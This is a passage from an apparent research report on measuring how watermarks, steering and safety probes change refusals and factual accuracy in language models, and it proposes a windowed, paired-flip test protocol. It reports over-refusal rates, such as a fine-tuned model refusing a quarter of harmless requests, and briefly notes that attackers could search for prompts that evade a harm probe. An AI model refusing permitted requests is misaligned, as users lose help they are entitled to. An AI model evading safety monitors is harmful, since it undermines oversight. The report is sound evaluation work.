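The probe has an easier task because it classifies the model's output, and a disguised request still leads to a recognizably harmful answer. That advantage may shrink once attackers know about the probe and search for prompts that evade it too.

Stronger protection against attacks can come with more over-refusal. STAR-1, a method that fine-tunes the whole model, reduced the success rate of the nonsense-string attack to 3.8% in the distilled Llama, but that model refused 25.2% of harmless requests, compared with 11.6% with SafeToken. Zhang and colleagues found more over-refusal after recovery training in Llama-2 but not in Gemma-2.

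The probe wrongly stopped 0.4% of responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous, while lookahead wrongly stopped 6.2%. Gemma-2 already refused 14.0% of the same requests on its own, and neither check can undo those refusals. A probe is therefore the best-supported way to prevent lost refusals when an operator controls the model, but one trained to recognize harm won't detect factual errors such as a wrong date.

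### A rule that combines entropy, margin and role

For facts, the most practical approach may be to combine several imperfect signals. Entropy and margin help predict the shift, and the token's role gives a rough idea of the stake. Since a running program doesn't know the right token, it has to replace the margin with the lead, meaning the gap in logits between the most probable token and its nearest rival. For a watermark with a bonus of 2, the rule could work like this:

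1. Treat a position as decisive if it is among the first five tokens of the response, or if any candidate with a probability of at least 5% is a name, number, date or negation. In a reasoning model, include the first five tokens of the final answer.
2. At other positions, apply the watermark if entropy is above 0.3.
3. At decisive positions, apply it only if the lead is at least 4. Even if the nearest rival gets the bonus, the favorite then keeps a lead of 2, or 88% of the probability the two share.

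This rule would watermark a 60-to-40 choice between "big" and "large" and spare an equally close choice between May 12 and May 21. An entropy gate such as SWEET has to treat both the same way. Because the rule protects facts by their role, its entropy threshold can be lower than SWEET's, which would recover some of the detectability lost by sparing them. The third step is safe only when the size of the bonus is limited. An intervention that bans tokens or raises the temperature should skip decisive positions, however large the top token's lead is.

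The rule is untested, and the thresholds above are guesses. Eshraghi and colleagues' methods are the closest to it, but they select tokens by how well the activations match a desired behavior and use entropy only for comparison. A program would also need to recognize a token's role quickly, before writing it, and the detector would have to reproduce those decisions from the finished text. Even if this worked, the rule would preserve false dates and mistaken refusals that the model was already likely to produce, and altered words between the facts could still weaken the response's link to its source.

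## How to test an intervention position by position

Comparing scores from before and after an intervention is not enough to test a rule like this. A single score for a whole response or benchmark can show that the intervention did damage, but not whether the damage came from the opening, a date or the words in between.

### What an average hides

Suppose two interventions each act on a 200-token response. The first changes a single token, lowering the probability of the word that begins a refusal from 99% to 1%. The second changes all 200 tokens, each a choice between two equally good words, and lowers the probability of the more likely word from 60% to about 49.4%.

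| | One decisive token | 200 harmless choices |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence where the intervention acts | 4.50 | 0.0225 |
| Mean KL divergence per token | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Tokens expected to change | 1 | 21 |
| Refusals lost, if the stake is 1 or 0 | 98 points | 0 points |

The two interventions have the same mean, but the first removes nearly every refusal and the second removes none. The number of changed tokens doesn't predict the damage either, because the second changes more than 20 times as many as the first.

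A low enough mean KL divergence would guarantee that an intervention does little damage, because the probability of any outcome can change by at most √(total KL/2). But the mean would have to be at most 0.000001 to guarantee a change of no more than one percentage point over 200 tokens. A mean of 0.001 allows a change of up to 32 points.

Perplexity also lets gains and losses cancel. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), a study of compressed models, points out that symmetric noise in the log-probabilities leaves perplexity unchanged. If one decisive token fell from 99% to 1% and the other 199 each became 2.3% more likely, perplexity would stay the same. The study recommends also reporting KL divergence, which avoids the cancellation but still averages over tokens.

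Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how much this averaging matters by counting how often the most likely token changed in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The share of tokens that changed closely matched total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities), with a median ratio of 1.05. For a given mean KL divergence, the number of changed tokens varied fourfold across models and kinds of text, mainly because a few tokens accounted for most of the divergence in some texts.

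Total variation is therefore a better guide to how many tokens change, but it doesn't measure how those changes affect accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same mean KL divergence and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and the other raised it by 4.8.

Averaging over the right tokens can work much better. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a study by Fang and colleagues in which perplexity on the 9% of tokens that depend most on distant context had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance. Perplexity on the other 91% had almost no correlation with it. The study compared how well models use long texts, so it doesn't show that the same 9% would determine whether a model refuses.

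### The protocol

To locate the damage, a test has to measure outcomes as well as probabilities and change the intervention at some positions but not others.

1. Run every prompt with and without the intervention, with the same settings and the same seeds. Run the unaltered model again with new seeds as a control.
2. Count flips in each direction separately, for truthfulness, harmful compliance and over-refusal.
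3. Switch the intervention on in only one window at a time: the opening, the factual tokens or everything else.
4. Switch it on everywhere except that window.
5. Where a pair flips, put the original and altered tokens after the same prefix and resample to estimate the stake.
6. Repeat with new seeds and, for a watermark, with new keys.

The control matters because unaltered responses also differ from one another. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time, two independent responses will disagree 18% of the time without any intervention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this control, comparing two samples from the same model. The method it adapts also used positive controls, which are changes already known to have an effect. The positive control here could be a forced compliant opening, since a test that can't detect that effect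 won't detect the effect of a mild watermark.

Let a be the share of answers that turn false and b the share that turn true. Over n pairs, the standard error of the net loss is

√(a + b − (a − b)²) / √n

Ye and colleagues found that a watermark called TextSeal changed 7.7% of answers from true to false and 3.8% from false to true across 1,000 pairs. The net loss is 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points.

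### Switching windows on and off

Switching the intervention on in one window shows whether a change there is enough to cause damage, while switching it off there shows how much of the total damage depends on that window. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often treat evidence that a change is enough to cause an effect as proof that the effect depends on it, and recommends testing both.

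In the earlier meeting-date example, watermarking only the date, or only the words before it, lowered the right date's probability by 22 points, and watermarking both lowered it by 68. The date's measured effect is therefore 22 points in an on-only test and 46 points (68 minus 22) in an off-only test. The effects of the two windows add up to 44 points in the on-only tests and 92 in the off-only tests. The true total of 68 lies between these sums because 24 points arise only when both windows are watermarked, and the on-only tests miss those points while the off-only tests count them twice.

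The opposite pattern is also possible. If a harmful answer can start in either the opening or the next sentence, intervening in either window alone does a lot of damage, but sparing just one of them prevents little of it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to similar experiments on a network's internal parts, gives a toy case in which breaking each part in turn identifies all three that the behavior needs, while repairing each part in turn identifies only the one that is sufficient by itself.

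*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, provides a precedent from research on reasoning. It compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models' next-token probabilities were almost the same at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Inserting a small share of the trained model's tokens into the base model's responses gradually recovered the gain in accuracy, and a similarly small share of base-model tokens in the trained model's responses erased it.

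The differences were largest near the start of responses and rose slightly again near the end. Under one of the methods, some occurred at positions where the base model had been confident, which an entropy threshold would have missed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) runs an on-only test that uses the trained model's token only at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models prefer different tokens. Both studies choose positions by how much the models disagree, so a test of openings and facts would need windows fixed in advance.

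Ye and colleagues ran an off-only test when they protected factual tokens, but they also readjusted the watermark's strength. Readjusting is right for comparing two watermarks that a company might deploy, but the strength should stay fixed when the goal is to locate damage, because raising it adds damage in the other windows. They did not run the on-only test, which would mean watermarking only the factual tokens, after an unaltered prefix.

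Some details need settling before the test starts:

- **Overlap.** A name among the first five tokens belongs to either the opening or the factual tokens, and the evaluator has to choose one.
- **Size.** "Everything else" may contain 170 of 200 tokens, so it can do the most damage just by being the largest. Random windows with as many tokens as the opening provide a fair comparison.
- **Reasoning models.** These need separate windows for the first words of the reasoning, its last words and the first words of the answer.
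- **Steering.** A model stores the activations of earlier tokens and reuses them, so a vector added in the opening still affects later tokens after the program stops adding it. Recomputing the stored activations from the text alone separates the effect of the changed words from the effect of the changed activations.

For fine-tuning, a program can take tokens from the fine-tuned model inside the window and from the original model outside it.

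### Resampling, seeds and keys

Resampling takes a lot of compute, so it is best kept for pairs that flip. To find where the damage occurs, the evaluator can give the original model longer and longer prefixes of the altered response and look for the point where V falls. This is better than picking the first token that differs within a pair, which may be harmless, such as "large" instead of "big". With 200 continuations for each of two tokens, the standard error of the stake is up to 5 percentage points. After the search, the evaluator should estimate the stake again with fresh samples, because searching for the largest fall tends to pick positions where chance exaggerated the fall.

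Repeated responses reduce one kind of noise but not another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between prompts from the variation between responses to the same prompt:

Variance of the average score = (variance between prompts + variance within prompts / K) / n

n is the number of prompts, and K is the number of responses to each. In Miller's example, where the prompts' success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, two responses per prompt cut the variance by a third compared with one response, and four cut it by half. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds.

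For individual refusals, *The Instability of Safety* compared the label from a single Llama-3.1-8B response with the label from many. The two labels matched 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% at a temperature of 1.0. Using three responses at that temperature raised agreement to only about 95%.

Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a mistake unless the model will run at that temperature. Miller shows that it can change the average score and even increase the variation between prompts. It would also produce fewer of the unlikely tokens we need to find when testing for rare failures.

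Watermark keys add a third source of noise. In the earlier Gumbel watermark example, one key in ten raised over-refusal to 45% and the rest gave zero. The standard deviation between keys is therefore 13.5 points, so even an average over 20 keys has a standard error of 3 points. The range across keys is worth reporting as well as the average.

Software can do much of the arithmetic. *evalci* (2026) describes a program that compares paired results when each prompt has several responses. When its developers reanalyzed a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighboring models were no longer statistically significant. A protocol with several windows also makes many comparisons, so it needs to correct for them too.

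### Clear-cut and borderline prompts

An overall refusal rate depends heavily on which prompts the benchmark contains. Suppose an intervention adds 2 to the logit of a compliant word, and the model would otherwise refuse a clear-cut harmful request with 99% probability and a borderline one with 60%. The refusal rate falls by 6 points on the first kind and 43 on the second. The same intervention would therefore lower the overall rate by about 10 points on a benchmark with 10% borderline requests and by about 25 points on one with 50%.

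A benchmark's overall compliance rate depends on its mix of requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Llama-3.1-8B fully complied with 5.9% of all requests but with 45.9% of those about copyrighted material, so adding or removing copyright requests would change the overall rate a great deal.

An evaluator can sort prompts into clear-cut and uncertain ones by running the unaltered model about 20 times on each, then using a fresh set of responses for the main comparison. If the same responses were reused, prompts that looked clear-cut by luck would seem to get worse when run again. Even 20 refusals out of 20 are consistent with a true refusal rate as low as 86%, so the clear-cut group will include some uncertain prompts.

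Separate figures for borderline and clear-cut requests also help in deciding what to do. Borderline requests reveal small shifts with few samples, but a lost refusal there may involve something minor, such as a song lyric. Lost refusals on clear-cut requests are rarer and usually more serious.

A test should report harmful compliance and over-refusal together for every window, because a test on harmful requests alone can miss differences in over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* trained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals that put the refusal statement either first or last. Both versions complied with 2% of the requests in one harmful set, but on harmless questions that sound dangerous, the statement-first version gave a proper answer 39% of the time and the statement-last version 60%. The judge counted partial refusals separately from real answers. Otherwise, a response that starts politely and then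 withholds the help would count as compliance.

### How many responses it takes

Rare failures need large samples. Suppose an intervention raises the failure rate from p₁ = 1% to p₂ = 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first bracket squared is 7.84, the second bracket is 0.0295, and the difference squared is 0.0001, so n is about 2,300. The table gives n for other changes.

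| Failure rate | Responses per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |

The formula assumes independent responses, ideally each to a different prompt. Several responses to the same prompt can each count as a separate observation only if the conclusion is limited to the prompts tested. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

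Pairing can greatly reduce the sample size needed. If every response that failed without the intervention still fails with it, about 780 pairs are enough. But if failures in the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the sample size at all. That can happen even with the same seed, when an early changed token makes the rest of the response diverge.

The full protocol has eight versions: three on-only, three off-only, one with the intervention everywhere and one without it. At 2,300 responses per version, it requires about 18,400 responses to harmful requests and another 18,400 to harmless ones, before any repetition over keys.

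Errors by an automated judge further raise the number of responses needed. If a judge mistakes 1% of proper refusals for compliance, the measured rates become about 2% and 3%, and each version needs about 3,900 responses. In *The Instability of Safety*, two judges gave the same label only 89.1% of the time, although many of the disagreements may be over responses that gave partial help.

### Reading probabilities instead of sampling

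Reading the next-token probabilities directly avoids much of this work. One run of the network over the prompt (a forward pass) gives the probability of every possible first token, so a rise in one token's probability from 1% to 2% on that prompt is visible without sampling any responses. Miller recommends this when the first token is the whole answer and the model doesn't reason first, because it removes all the sampling noise, though not the variation between prompts.

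Measuring refusals takes more than the first word, because "I" can begin either a refusal or an answer. The probability that a response opens with "I cannot" is the probability of "I" multiplied by the probability of "cannot" after "I". For a green-list watermark, the same logits are enough to calculate the effect of any key, so testing a thousand keys takes almost no extra computation.

The damage formula turns these probabilities into outcomes. Suppose a model starts its response to a borderline harmful request with "I cannot" 60% of the time and "I can" 40% of the time. Sampling from the original model shows that V, the chance of a proper refusal, is 0.98 after the first opening and 0.05 after the second. The overall chance of a refusal is

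0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.61

With a bonus of 2, a key that favors "can" over "cannot" lowers this to 0.21, and a key that does the opposite raises it to 0.90. Calculating these figures requires no new responses. The calculation is exact when the watermark acts only on that one choice, because the original model then writes everything after it. An off-only test still requires full responses, as does measuring damage that builds up through later words.

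Using first-token probabilities without checking what follows is much less reliable. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these probabilities heavily misrepresented chat models' full answers to multiple-choice questions, especially on sensitive topics where a refusal was likely. The probabilities were also more sensitive to the format of the prompt than the full answers were. The usual method compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, but a chat model may begin with "My answer is" or "I'm sorry". If the four letters together have a probability of only 2%, their ranking describes responses that the model almost never gives.

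*Look at the Text* (2024) found that full answers were also more robust to changes in the questions than answers read from the first token. The two were about equally robust when the first token agreed with the full answer, which happened in only one of the models tested, Mistral.

A large change in the first token can also have almost no effect on the outcome. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, the chat version of Gemma4-31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 99.5% and its twentieth most likely about 0.00003%. Forcing it to start with the twentieth hardly affected its accuracy in school mathematics. The same change lowered the base version's accuracy from 70.0% to 55.3%, even though its first-token probabilities were much more spread out. Someone looking only at the probabilities would have expected the chat version to lose more accuracy.

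Reasoning models are the hardest to test, because they often open with "Okay" or "Alright" whether or not they go on to refuse. The first word of the answer is more informative, but its probability can be measured only after the model has written its reasoning. Ri and colleagues could predict refusals from the activations at the first reasoning token, so a probe could give an earlier estimate. An evaluator would still have to check the probe against full responses from the altered model, because a steering vector can change the probe's reading directly without changing whether the model refuses, and fine-tuning can make the probe out of date.

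Probabilities are best for screening many prompts, strengths and keys, and full responses are best for measuring the damage in the cases that look worst. A random sample of the remaining cases also needs full responses, because screening the opening can't reveal a wrong date 100 tokens later.

### How much of this EntroBench covers

In *EntroBench*, Qin, Tu and colleagues (2026) compare eight watermarks on seven tasks at three levels of entropy. They search for suitable settings for each watermark on a common dataset, so that a badly chosen strength doesn't decide the comparison. No method performed consistently at all three levels, and the trade-off between detectability and output quality varied with both task and entropy. Ordinary user edits not meant to remove the watermark could also weaken the signal substantially.

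This paper covers the part of the protocol on fair settings and tests watermarks on a wider range of text than a single question-answering task provides. The abstract does not mention flips between paired responses, refusals, or windows where the watermark is on or off.

Comparing tasks by entropy is also a poor substitute for comparing windows, because a high-entropy story may contain a name that has to stay the same, and a predictable summary may contain one uncertain date. Adding paired flips and the three windows to a benchmark like this would show whether a watermark that does well on predictable text preserves the facts in it.
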